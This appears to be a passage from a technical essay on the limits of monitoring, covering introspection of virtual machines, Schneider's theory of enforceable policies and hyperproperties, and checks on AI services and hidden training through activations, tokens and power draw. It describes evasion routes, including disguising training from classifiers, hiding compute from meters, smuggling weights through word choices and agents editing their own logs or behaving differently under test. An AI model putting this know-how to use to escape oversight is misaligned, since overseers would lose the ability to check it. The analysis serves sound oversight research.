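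Jones and colleagues hid one process in guests that were starting up to 100 other processes every second. Lycosid detected the hidden process every time, although it needed several minutes under the heaviest load. It raised no false alarms in an 11-hour run with nothing hidden. That result is consistent with a rate of one false alarm a year, but the run was far too short to confirm it. Lycosid slowed compiling a program, a typical demanding task, by only 0.7%.

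The count shows that a process is hidden but not which one. To identify it, Lycosid adds up the processor time that the hypervisor measures for all processes and subtracts the total for the processes that the guest admits to:

*H* = Σ*V* − Σ*G*

Here *V* is the time the hypervisor measures for a process, *G* is the time the guest reports for one, and *H* is the time left unexplained. Lycosid looks for the process whose measured time best accounts for the changes in *H*. In the main tests, with either one or five hidden processes among as many as 50, it identified the hidden ones correctly. When a hidden process ran for an average of only 2.5 milliseconds between half-second pauses, Lycosid did not identify it in any trial, but it did not pick a wrong process either. Jones and colleagues also tried forcing processes to run longer so that the hidden one would stand out, which requires the monitor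 to alter the guest it is watching.

Lycosid still assumes that it receives the same process list an administrator would see. If it doesn't, the comparison may reveal nothing. An intruder might also mislead it by changing how the guest manages memory while keeping every visible account consistent. Jones and colleagues consider this harder than misleading earlier monitors, but they still describe Lycosid as "differently" subject to evasion.

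Jain and colleagues connect this approach with an idea from networks of computers that do not trust one another. If a computer sends two contradictory signed messages, anyone who holds both can prove that it misbehaved. They suggest that a monitor should look for similar contradictions throughout a guest's life, not only between training and use.

The comparison is less exact for a guest, which does not sign its memory. A contradiction may come from an ordinary update still in progress, which is why Lycosid needs so many samples. A real contradiction shows that at least one account is false, but the monitor needs other evidence to decide which. Agreement proves less, because a guest can mislead the monitor consistently.

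### Rules that keep the guest running

Some rules are hard to break because the guest depends on them. Researchers learned some of these rules by making a clean kernel crash. Jain and colleagues call those rules robust signatures and consider them immune to malicious changes to the kernel's live data.

The rules are better at finding a process record than at showing that everything in it is true. A kernel needs valid pointers in a process record, but it can run a process under any name. A search based on these rules could therefore find a hidden process but report a false name for it. The rules also hold only if the watched guest runs the same kernel code as the clean copy, since a different kernel might crash under different conditions.

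### Evidence that the guest has to supply

The monitors described above generally try to work with an unmodified guest. Jain and colleagues suggest modifying the guest operating system so that it helps with its own inspection. They call this paraverification, after paravirtualization, in which developers make small changes to an operating system so that it runs better on a hypervisor.

In paraverification, the guest operating system has to give the hypervisor evidence that it is doing what a program asked, in a form the hypervisor can check. InkTag works this way. When a trusted program asks the operating system to make a file available in the program's memory, the program also reports the request to the hypervisor. When the operating system changes the program's page tables to carry out the request, it has to tell the hypervisor which request the change serves.

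The hypervisor then checks that the change affects an appropriate part of the program's memory, that the processor will return to the program in a sensible state, and that the contents of the pages match stored hashes of the file. If the operating system supplied the wrong file, the hashes would not match.

Unlike introspection, however, InkTag is meant to protect a trusted program from a malicious operating system, and that program supplies the hypervisor with information about what should happen. A monitor looking for malicious programs usually has no such trusted source. InkTag's approach also requires modifying the guest, which owners may not want. Bauman and colleagues concluded in 2015 that researchers still had to establish how much the approach could achieve.

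### How far to trust a piece of evidence

These replies to the strong semantic gap all follow the principle that evidence is only as strong as it is hard for the watched system to fake. If the kernel is compromised, the name "bash" in a process record is weak evidence that bash is running, because the kernel can write any name there. An interruption by the processor when bash's code starts to run is much stronger evidence, because the guest cannot run that code without triggering it. A matching file hash is strong evidence of the file's contents because it is also hard to fake.

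Whether the watched system can falsify evidence depends on the security of the layers below it. Bauman and colleagues list several published attacks on hypervisors, and an intruder who controls the hypervisor may be able to falsify evidence that a guest could not. Researchers have responded by moving monitors down into hardware, shrinking the hypervisor, and using formal methods to prove that its code lacks certain flaws. Each approach reduces what the monitor's users must take on trust, but none can eliminate it.

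### From kernels to AI agents

An AI agent with administrator rights can add code to its guest's kernel, so a monitor watching it faces the strong semantic gap. Everything above applies to the agent as it would to a human intruder.

The principle extends to the agent's own log and to the model by analogy. The analogy works fairly well for the log, which resembles the guest's process list and is weak evidence if a dishonest agent can edit it. Traffic through the virtual network card is stronger evidence, because the agent's machine cannot send a backup over that card without creating traffic. The assumption about training and use also applies to the model. If a model behaves one way in tests and another way in use, a monitor trained on the tests will misjudge it.

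The analogy is much weaker for the model's activations. A kernel's data structures have documented meanings, and anyone with the source code can check a monitor's reading against it. Nobody assigned meanings to a model's activations, so researchers have to work out by experiment what a pattern of activations represents. The strong gap is still open for kernels, but the weak gap is largely solved. Even the weak gap is open for activations, because an accurate copy of the numbers does not show what they mean.

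The analogy also fails because the risk of a crash, for example from a wrong pointer, limits how a kernel can falsify its records. A model's explanations of its actions have no comparable constraint, because the model can usually keep working after writing a false one.

Introspection researchers also assumed a known adversary, an intruder who wanted to hide something, and they tried to recover the facts. With an AI agent, the facts may be clear but not the agent's aim. Agent B falsifies nothing, so even records neither agent could forge would not distinguish its backup from agent A's.

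## Which rules can be enforced from a record of actions

Even with a complete and accurate record of an agent's steps, a monitor cannot enforce every rule. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which rules it cannot enforce. Fred Schneider, of Cornell University, proved the main result in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

Schneider considered monitors that check each step of a program just before it happens and stop the program if the step would break a rule. Firewalls and most protections in operating systems and hardware work this way. Such a monitor has access to the trace so far, meaning the ordered record of the steps in this run, but not to what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

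### Policies, properties and safety properties

Schneider describes a system by the set of all traces it could produce. A security policy is a predicate *P* on such sets, meaning a test that each set either passes or fails. A system with trace set *S* satisfies the policy if *P*(*S*) is true. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers both a ban on opening the password file and a requirement that response times average less than one second across all runs.

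For some policies, it is enough to check each trace separately. Schneider calls a policy a property if there is a test *p* on single traces such that:

(1) *P*(*S*) is true exactly when *p*(*t*) is true for every trace *t* in *S*.

The ban on opening the password file is a property, but the requirement about average response time is not, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

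A rule is a safety property if every violation of it appears in a finite part of one trace and nothing that happens later can repair it. For example, "never open the password file" is a safety property, because once a program has opened the file, no later step can undo the violation. The term comes from work on program correctness in the 1970s and has no special connection with AI safety.

### Why a monitor can enforce only safety properties

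Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only policies that are safety properties. The proof follows from the monitor's limitations.

The monitor observes one run, so its test must apply to a single trace. The policy must therefore be a property, as in condition (1).

The monitor also cannot see the future. Take a rule that a receipt must follow every payment. Just after a payment the trace breaks the rule, although a receipt would put it right. But the program might stop at that moment. A monitor that had let the payment through in the hope of a receipt would then have allowed a violation. To be sure of preventing one, it has to block the payment, and this also rules out every run in which the receipt would have followed. A policy that the monitor can enforce exactly must therefore satisfy a second condition:

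(2) If *p*(*u*) is false for a finite trace *u*, then *p* is also false for every continuation of *u*.

Finally, a monitor that rejects a run has to do so at some particular step, after a finite time:

(3) If *p*(*t*) is false, then *p*(*u*) is false for some finite beginning *u* of *t*.

By conditions (2) and (3), every forbidden trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which makes the policy a safety property.

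The theorem does not work in reverse, since there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. Schneider's example, described below, involves time. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider narrowed the class further, for instance by noting that a monitor must be able to compute its test on any finite trace. They also separated two reasons a monitor might fail. It may lack the computing power to reach the right decision from the events it observes, in which case a better monitor might succeed, or it may be unable to observe the events that matter, in which case more computing power will not help.

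### No sending after a file has been read

Schneider's simplest example is a rule that prevents leaks by forbidding a program to send anything after it has read a file. The monitor enforces the rule by running an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. This one has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where it allows every step. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to "file read", where it allows every step except a send. It never returns to the first state.

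Here is the automaton on a short trace:

| Step | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a request for the weather forecast | No file read | Allow | No file read |
| Read `salaries.txt` | No file read | Allow | File read |
| Add up the salaries | File read | Allow | File read |
| Send a colleague the message "Running late" | File read | Stop the program | None |

The check takes little computation because the monitor only has to store whether the program has read a file. But the message it blocked was harmless, because the rule was meant to keep files like the salary file from leaking, and the message contained nothing from that file. The monitor cannot enforce "no leaks" exactly, for reasons given below, so it enforces a stricter rule about the order of steps. Schneider points out that any stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may stop acceptable runs.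 For example, a rule that permits no runs prevents every leak but also stops every acceptable run.

The nightly backup reads files and then sends them to another machine, so this rule would stop the backup that agent A's user asked for as well as the one that agent B set up for itself.

The automaton also depends on how its designer defines "send" and "read". Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the definition has to include them all. Every relevant step also has to reach the monitor, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor's state, so the earlier worries about a dishonest guest apply here too.

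Researchers now apply rules about sequences of steps to AI agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests such rules on recorded attacks from existing security benchmarks. Rules that use timing, or how events relate to one another, can separate harmful from harmless sequences more finely, but they depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write into. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates runtime monitors as the best available combination of practicality and demonstrated benefit, but finds that their guarantees cover only one step or a few.

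### Access, availability and information flow

Schneider applied his theorem to three common kinds of security policy.

A monitor can enforce access control because a violation is a finite trace that ends with someone attempting an operation they have no right to, and the monitor can stop the program at that step.

A monitor cannot enforce availability if the rule is that nobody waits forever for a resource. However long someone has waited, the next step might give them access, so no finite trace shows a violation. With a time limit, such as 30 seconds, the rule becomes a safety property, because a wait of 31 seconds is a violation that nothing later can undo. A monitor still cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program in time, though halting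 does little to help the person who is waiting.

Rules about information flow can't be enforced from a record of actions for a different reason. They aren't properties in the technical sense, because a single run isn't enough to tell whether they were broken. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and only another run would show that.

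*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit itself, choosing freely each time. Each trace records the secret followed by the output, so the possible traces are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Either output can occur with either secret, so the system satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second system always leaks the secret by outputting it, so its only possible traces are 00 and 11.

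The leaky system's two traces, 00 and 11, are also traces of the first system. A monitor that lets the first system run undisturbed has to accept both, so it will accept everything the leaky system does. Worse, a monitor that stopped the runs 01 and 10 would turn the first system into the leaky one. This cannot happen with a safety property, because removing runs never creates a violation.

### Rules about many runs

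Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for a rule about the whole set of a system's possible traces. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, where each inner set contains the possible traces of a system that the rule allows. Every property can be written as a hyperproperty, but rules about information flow or average response time can only be written as hyperproperties.

Some hyperproperties resemble safety properties because a few finite traces together can show a violation that no further runs would repair. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule *k*-safety if *k* traces are always enough to show a violation. For example, the rule that a system must give the same public output whenever it has the same public input is 2-safety, because two runs with the same public input and different public outputs show a permanent violation. Clarkson and Schneider also describe a secret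 split into *k* pieces, where the system must never output all the pieces across its runs. Showing a violation of this rule might take *k* runs.

Violations of other hyperproperties are harder to prove. No finite number of runs can show that a system breaks the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If an observer of the secret-bit system sees the runs 00 and 11, this doesn't prove a leak, because the system may also be able to produce 01 and 10. Two runs are enough to show a violation of the stricter rule that equal public inputs must give equal outputs, but that rule also rejects the harmless system that can output either bit whatever the secret is.

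An observer must be able to reset and restart a system to collect several runs of it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a *k*-safety rule about one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running side by side, so an observer who can run the copies can check the rule with methods for single traces. A monitor that watches one agent do one job can't do this, because it has no second copy to compare with the first.

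*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes logics that researchers have since developed for such rules and algorithms to check them, including some for monitoring. It lists information flow, robustness and knowledge among the requirements that cannot be checked by examining runs one at a time.

An administrator can sometimes enforce a rule without being able to detect violations of it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder containing a file whose existence must stay secret. A program obeys the rule if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. No monitor can determine this by watching the program. But an administrator can have the program rewritten before it runs so that any listing of the folder omits the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, and doesn't change its behavior if it would have ignored the file anyway.

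### Monitors that change actions

Schneider's monitors can only stop a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also hold actions back and insert them later. They call the mathematical model of such a monitor an edit automaton.

One example is a rule that any program that does something must eventually perform an audit. This isn't a safety property, because a program that hasn't performed the audit could still do so later. A monitor that can only stop programs would have to block the first action. A monitor that can edit actions can hold them back while reporting to the program that they succeeded, then release them all once the program performs the audit. If the program never does, none of its actions take effect outside the monitor, so the rule isn't broken.

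Ligatti and colleagues proved that editing monitors can enforce infinite renewal properties, a class of rules that includes every safety property and some others. Under such a rule, an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. The monitor must also be able to compute whether a finite beginning is acceptable, and the rule must allow a program to do nothing. Database transactions are a typical case, since a half-finished transaction is unacceptable but a completed one is fine.

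The method works only if the monitor can convincingly simulate an action. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should be sent.

AI agents often take irreversible actions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses a gate that must approve or block each of an agent's tool calls before the call takes effect. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An editing monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but the gate cannot. If it approves the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. Ray proves that such gates can enforce only safety properties, and only those for which the gate can keep track of the necessary information. Editing monitors therefore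 lose most of their extra power when an agent's actions are irreversible.

Even a safety property can be hard to apply. A gate can cap an agent's daily transfers to each recipient just by keeping running totals. But to stop the agent from emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, the gate needs a judgment about whether a text contains personal information, and Ray notes that only a fallible judge can provide one. Ray's theorem assumes these judgments are correct, so mistakes weaken the guarantee.

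### Actions that a monitor can see but not stop

The time limit example showed that some safety properties are unenforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains exactly when this happens. It distinguishes actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

A monitor can enforce only the first of the following two safety properties. The first forbids logging in for at least three units of time after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can observe both and block any login that comes too early. The second requires a delivery within three units of time after a request. This rule is violated when the clock ticks a fourth time without a delivery, and the monitor cannot stop the tick.

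In general, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an action the monitor can stop. Basin and colleagues prove that this condition and two technical ones are together necessary and sufficient, whereas Schneider's condition was only necessary. They also point out that detecting violations is easier than preventing them. For example, a monitor can report a late delivery that it could not have prevented.

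The same distinction applies to the memory monitors described earlier. A hypervisor that intercepts writes can enforce a rule against changing the system-call table, but a monitor that scans memory periodically can only check whether the guest has broken it.

### Why one trace does not fix a purpose

None of these refinements gives a monitor access to a second run. Ligatti and colleagues note that even an editing monitor observes only individual runs, so it too can enforce only properties. This makes trouble for any rule about what an action is for. The argument is short:

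1. The monitor's verdict depends only on the trace.
2. Two systems can produce the same trace while pursuing different ends.
3. When they do, the monitor gives both the same verdict, so its verdict cannot separate them.

The first premise describes the kind of monitor in question. If the same trace came up twice, the monitor would have no basis for deciding differently. (A monitor could toss a coin, but the coin would know nothing about the system's ends either.)

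The edits to the task list by agents A and B are one example of the second premise. *On Purpose and by Necessity* (Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, 2018) gives another, from European data protection law. The law limits the purposes for which a company may use personal data, but program code usually contains nothing that represents a purpose. An online shop's staff might use a customer's email address to announce a late delivery, advertise a product or campaign for a politician. A record that the mailing program fetched the address is consistent with all three uses.

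A fuller record that included the text of the message might settle those cases. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) describes a harder one. A hospital physician also owns a private practice that offers a special test on X-rays. The physician takes a patient's X-ray, cannot reach a diagnosis from it, and sends it to the practice for the test. Hospital rules allow this for treatment but not for profit. The log shows every step, and each makes sense as treatment, but a physician who wanted the fee could have produced the same log.

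The third step is simple logic, and it also holds for verdicts expressed as probabilities. A monitor might learn from past cases that 95% of such edits to a task list are legitimate backups. That figure could be accurate and useful, but the monitor would still assign the same 95% to both agent A and agent B.

### What one run can settle, and what takes many

Questions about an agent differ in how much evidence it would take to answer them:

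| Question | One trace | Comparison of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent send anything after reading a file? | Settles it | Not needed |
| Does what the agent discloses depend on information that its task does not cover? | Cannot settle it | Can settle it, or give statistical evidence |
| Is the agent pursuing one end or another, if both call for the same actions in every situation? | Cannot settle it | Cannot settle it |

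*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for disclosure. In its example, a user asks an AI assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The assistant's offers can depend on which times are free but must not depend on why the other times are busy. Suppose the same times are free in two runs, but one busy period is an ordinary meeting in the first run and a confidential interview in the second. The assistant offers Tuesday in the first run and Thursday in the second. Either offer is allowed by itself. If nothing else differs and the assistant does not choose at random, the two runs together show that the confidential reason affected the offer.

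Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor of single traces that never raises a false alarm will detect no violations of this rule. The proof relies on the fact that the rule forbids a certain kind of difference between runs, and a single run does not differ from itself. Every trace therefore complies when taken alone, and any alarm about one would be false. A monitor could block every message the assistant sends after reading the calendar, much like Schneider's automaton, but then the assistant could not propose a meeting.

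Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which makes the comparison harder. The assistant might have offered Tuesday once and Thursday once by chance. Pandey and colleagues show that for any single observation, one can construct an agent that keeps the secret and another that leaks it, either of which could have produced that observation. Comparing many runs can reveal a difference in how often the assistant offers each day, but this evidence is statistical, so a conclusion drawn from it could still be wrong.

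This rule tests whether one thing depends on another, although Pandey and colleagues call it a rule about purpose. An assistant could fail the test because the word "confidential" influenced its choice of day, even if it wasn't trying to reveal the interview.

Even a comparison of every possible run may not reveal whether the physician is acting for treatment or profit. Tschantz and colleagues point out that the same strategy, meaning a choice of action for every situation, can serve either purpose. Suppose insurers pay for the outside test only when there is a medical reason for it. A physician who cares only about the fee would then send exactly the same X-rays as a conscientious one, so an auditor who watched both treat every possible patient would find no difference.

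A rule that allowed one of these physicians and not the other would not count as a policy under Schneider's definition, which describes a system entirely by its possible traces. Two systems with the same traces therefore satisfy exactly the same policies. Hyperproperties have the same limit, and Clarkson and Schneider say that going beyond them would require a different notion of a system. Whether an agent's intent could remain undetermined once all its possible behaviour is known depends on what intent is.

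Tschantz and colleagues do not think this matters much for an audit, because a physician with the wrong reasons is still doing the right things. That is a fair reply if the comparison covers every situation that will arise, but in practice an auditor sees only some of them. If insurers began to pay for every test, the physician who wanted the fee might start sending clear X-rays as well, and an auditor could not have predicted this from the earlier logs.

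### Where a critic can attack the argument

A monitor can be given more than a trace, contrary to the first premise. Hamlen and colleagues allow a monitor to read the program's code. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt propose linking each use of data to a documented business process and having a manager approve messages whose purpose the software cannot determine. Such additions can help a great deal, but they change the monitor without refuting the argument. We still have to ask whether two systems with different ends could have produced the larger record.

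The second premise is more vulnerable. Some traces do fit every end, but Tschantz and colleagues show that others can rule an end out. Suppose the X-ray was clear enough for a diagnosis, but the physician sent it to the private practice anyway before making one. In their model, this step adds nothing and delays the diagnosis, so nobody planning only for treatment would take it. The auditor can conclude that the physician broke the rule.

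That conclusion depends on assuming that the physician plans well and that a second opinion has no value, so an honest mistake or excessive caution would look like a violation. Still, longer and more detailed records generally leave fewer possible explanations. An agent that opens a grading file may have found it by accident, but this is much harder to believe if the agent then copies the answers into its own work.

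Ruling out one purpose does not establish another, though. Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove from a log that someone acted only for a permitted purpose, because in any realistic setting some other purpose is likely to fit the same actions. A monitor has a better chance of showing that an agent's stated purpose cannot explain its actions than of confirming that this purpose was the real one.

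## Which facts about an AI system can be checked from outside

Many safety rules apply regardless of purpose. A company may forbid an agent from opening certain files, and an international agreement may forbid an operator from training new models on machines declared for other work. Anyone checking compliance with such a rule has to establish what happened, but not why. The checker may be the agent's owner, a customer of the company that runs the model, or a government inspector, and each has access to different evidence.

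The table lists eight facts that matter for safety, roughly from the easiest to the hardest to establish without interpreting a model's activations.

| Fact | Evidence | Whom or what one must trust | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which files, accounts and network addresses the system used | System calls, network traffic, login records | The kernel or a layer beneath it; the company that keeps the login records | Why it used them; what it did on other machines |
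| Whether it started other processes or copies | Program starts; the list of processes in memory | The kernel or a layer beneath it | Whether a copy is running on a machine that nobody is watching |
| How much time and money it used | Processor time; bills | The hypervisor; the company that sends the bill | What the time was for; spending through unknown accounts |
| Which model produced an output | The result from a trusted copy of the model | The copy, and the record of the input and settings | Why the model produced it |
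| Whether a machine was training or serving a model | Power draw or hardware counters | The sensor, and the recordings used to set up the check | What the model was learning, and what for |
| Whether protected data left | Files read; outgoing traffic | A monitor on every route out | What encrypted or reworded data contained |
| How much computing the machine did | Energy used | The power meter; the operator's account of the declared work | How much energy each operation took |
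| What a conversation was about | Size and timing of encrypted packets | The example conversations used to train the classifier | Who was asking, and why |

### What a system touched, started and used

A monitor in an uncompromised kernel can record the files an agent opens, the network addresses it contacts and the programs it starts. Account activity is harder to attribute, because an agent often works with its user's permissions, and an email company's login records may not distinguish the agent from the user.

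Copies of the agent are harder to rule out, because the agent program could run on another computer and call the same remote model. A monitor on the first machine might record the connection that set up the copy, but it would not record anything the copy did afterwards.

A layer that cannot falsify these records may still be able to withhold them. In Qu and colleagues' design for Arm's confidential virtual machines, the hypervisor can refuse to run the virtual machine or forward a scan request, which leaves the owner without an answer.

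Processor time is easy to measure because the hypervisor itself shares out the processor. Money leaves a record with whoever charges it. The amount of computing is much harder to establish if the inspector does not trust the operator, whose software could report a false count. A power meter on the supply cable avoids that software, and every operation uses some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing such a meter could miss. They divide the measured energy *E* into three parts:

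*E* = *r*<sub>d</sub>*C*<sub>d</sub> + *r*<sub>h</sub>*C*<sub>h</sub> + *E*<sub>0</sub>

Here *C*<sub>d</sub> and *C*<sub>h</sub> are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*<sub>d</sub> and *r*<sub>h</sub> are the average energy each kind takes, and *E*<sub>0</sub> is the energy used by everything else, such as cooling. The inspector measures only *E*. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A small number of operations that each take a lot of energy can therefore use exactly as much in total as a large number that each take little.

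Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips that a meter might be unable to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work.) This worst case combines extremes that may never occur together, but a schedule designed to hide work from the meter hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The limit fell from 1.16 to 0.059 if the inspector could also re-run the declared work and restrict how the machine operated. All these figures assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work actually ran.

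### Which model produced an output

Customers of an AI service send text to a named model and get text back, but they cannot see what runs in between. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, including using a smaller model, less precise arithmetic, a reduced reasoning budget, or a stored answer to a similar request. Bugs can also change the service without customers noticing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it.

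The same model can give different answers to the same input, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the chip and on what else it is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different outputs. A check that reruns the model and compares answers therefore has to tolerate these differences and still detect a substitution.

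*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that compares a model's internal activations without interpreting them. For every 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of output, the provider makes a 258-byte record of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text and counts how many of the 128 values differ substantially in size. This is faster than generating the text, because the copy can process all of it at once.

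In Ong and colleagues' tests, the check made no mistakes with a limit of 38 differences. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 differences. Runs with an altered prompt had at least 67, even when the alteration was a short instruction to praise tacos, and runs with a different model had at least 125. Ong and colleagues chose the limit after examining errors from the same honest runs, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, although the gap between 28 and 67 is reassuring. They expect small changes to a prompt or to a model's weights to be much harder to detect.

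Matching activations also leave open who wrote the text. As Karvonen and colleagues note, they show that the model could have processed this text, but not that it chose the words. Their own main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice. A model gives each possible next token a score. In the common method they studied, the software adds random noise to each score and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it. The method then measures how far the provider's token falls short of the verifier's:

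*δ* = (*ℓ*<sub>v</sub> + *Tg*<sub>v</sub>) − (*ℓ*<sub>p</sub> + *Tg*<sub>p</sub>)

Here *ℓ* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the noise, and *T* is the temperature, which sets how random the output is. The subscript v marks the verifier's token and p the provider's. If the tokens agree, *δ* is zero. Suppose the verifier's copy of the model gives "Tuesday" a total of 14.2 and "Thursday" 14.1. If the provider returned "Thursday", *δ* would be 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned a word with a total of 6.0, *δ* would be 8.2, far too large for rounding to be a likely cause.

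Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. Honest providers and the verifier chose the same token more than 98% of the time. When a provider stored the weights in only four bits each, a common way to save money, the verifier needed just 300 tokens to distinguish it from honest providers almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, a slightly wrong temperature remained hard to detect when the honest runs came from a mixture of hardware.

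The method needs many tokens because a slightly altered model usually writes the same words as the original, so it tests a batch of outputs rather than one sentence. A short command from an agent might contain too few tokens to test by itself.

Both checks need the model's weights, so a company can run them on its own service and anyone can run them on an open model, but a customer of a closed model cannot. Cryptographic proofs could remove this limit, but so far they are very slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one earlier system would take about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model, and 18 more days to check it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) aims for a lighter check that neither re-runs the model nor exposes its internal states. *FlashProve-Next* aims for proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary processor while the weights stay secret. Such a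 proof would show that the provider has a computation consistent with the declared model, but not which chip ran it.

The check rules out a substituted model as the explanation for an output, but it doesn't reveal the model's own reasons. If agent B's model is the declared one, its instruction to add the backup line would pass the check, and so would agent A's. A model that obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page would also pass, as long as the verifier included the page in the input.

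### Whether protected data left

A monitor can record that an agent read a salary file and later sent two megabytes to an unfamiliar address. This shows that the agent could have sent the salary data, but to confirm that it did, the monitor has to recognise the data in the traffic. Encryption prevents this unless the monitor can read the text before the machine encrypts it. The agent might also send a summary that shares no phrase with the file. A record of one run cannot establish whether such a summary depends on the file, because that requires comparing several runs.

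Showing that no data left the system is harder still, because the monitor has to cover every route. For example, someone could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in the word choices of the model's own answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies output checking to this problem. The check helps because hiding a message requires some freedom in choosing words, and Karvonen and colleagues found that once the seed is fixed, there are usually only two or three plausible tokens even where honest runs disagree.

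### Whether a machine is training or serving a model

Some proposed agreements on AI would restrict the training of large models but let companies keep using existing ones to answer users' requests. An inspector would need to know which of these a data centre was doing. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computing as processing the same amount for users, because the machine also has to calculate how to adjust the model's weights.

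Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and mistook 3.06% of other work for training.

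Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. They tested the classifier on each kind of disguise after training it on all the others, to imitate encountering a new one. It detected 43% to 87% of the hardest disguises, which they had designed using knowledge of how an earlier version worked, and at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs. These results depend on genuine readings, but an operator who controls the software could report false ones, so they say the scheme needs tamper-resistant hardware.

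An inspector with their own sensor may be able to tell what kind of work a chip is doing from its power draw. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training is recognizable because the chip draws less power during the step that updates the weights, when it is mostly waiting for memory. The classifier was also tested on four ways of disguising training that were not in its training data. It detected at least 99% of training under three of them and 48% to 88% under the fourth, which rose to at least 98% when they added a rule for detecting the update step. The disguises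 slowed training by 28% to 69%. The probe requires physical access to the machine and probably an inspector on site, and nobody has yet shown that the results hold for other chips.

A classifier like this learns from examples of training, so it may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a monitor only what permitted work looks like, and the monitor flags anything else. On a separate day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if this rate held, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. The test used one GPU and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it.

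The monitor depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the machine's idle time. That failure is obvious, but when the recordings contained some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. Inspectors can test a monitor by running known training. This test exposed one faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of the known training. However, a monitor can pass the test and still miss training that runs alongside permitted work.

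If inspectors aren't allowed near individual chips, they could meter the power supply to the whole building. Large training runs make the power draw rise and fall about once a second as thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. They still detected at least 87% of runs over a full day against the most effective disguise they found. However, the data came from a simulation. They also stress that the meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it.

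Even a correct verdict of "training" can cover very different activities, such as a hospital adapting a model to its records or a company secretly building a more powerful one. The verdict may also become less useful for regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that models increasingly gain ability from extra computing during use, and that training and use may become harder to tell apart.

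### What a conversation was about

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its approximate length. Many AI services send their answers a few words at a time, so an observer on the network, such as an internet provider, can record the size and timing of each piece.

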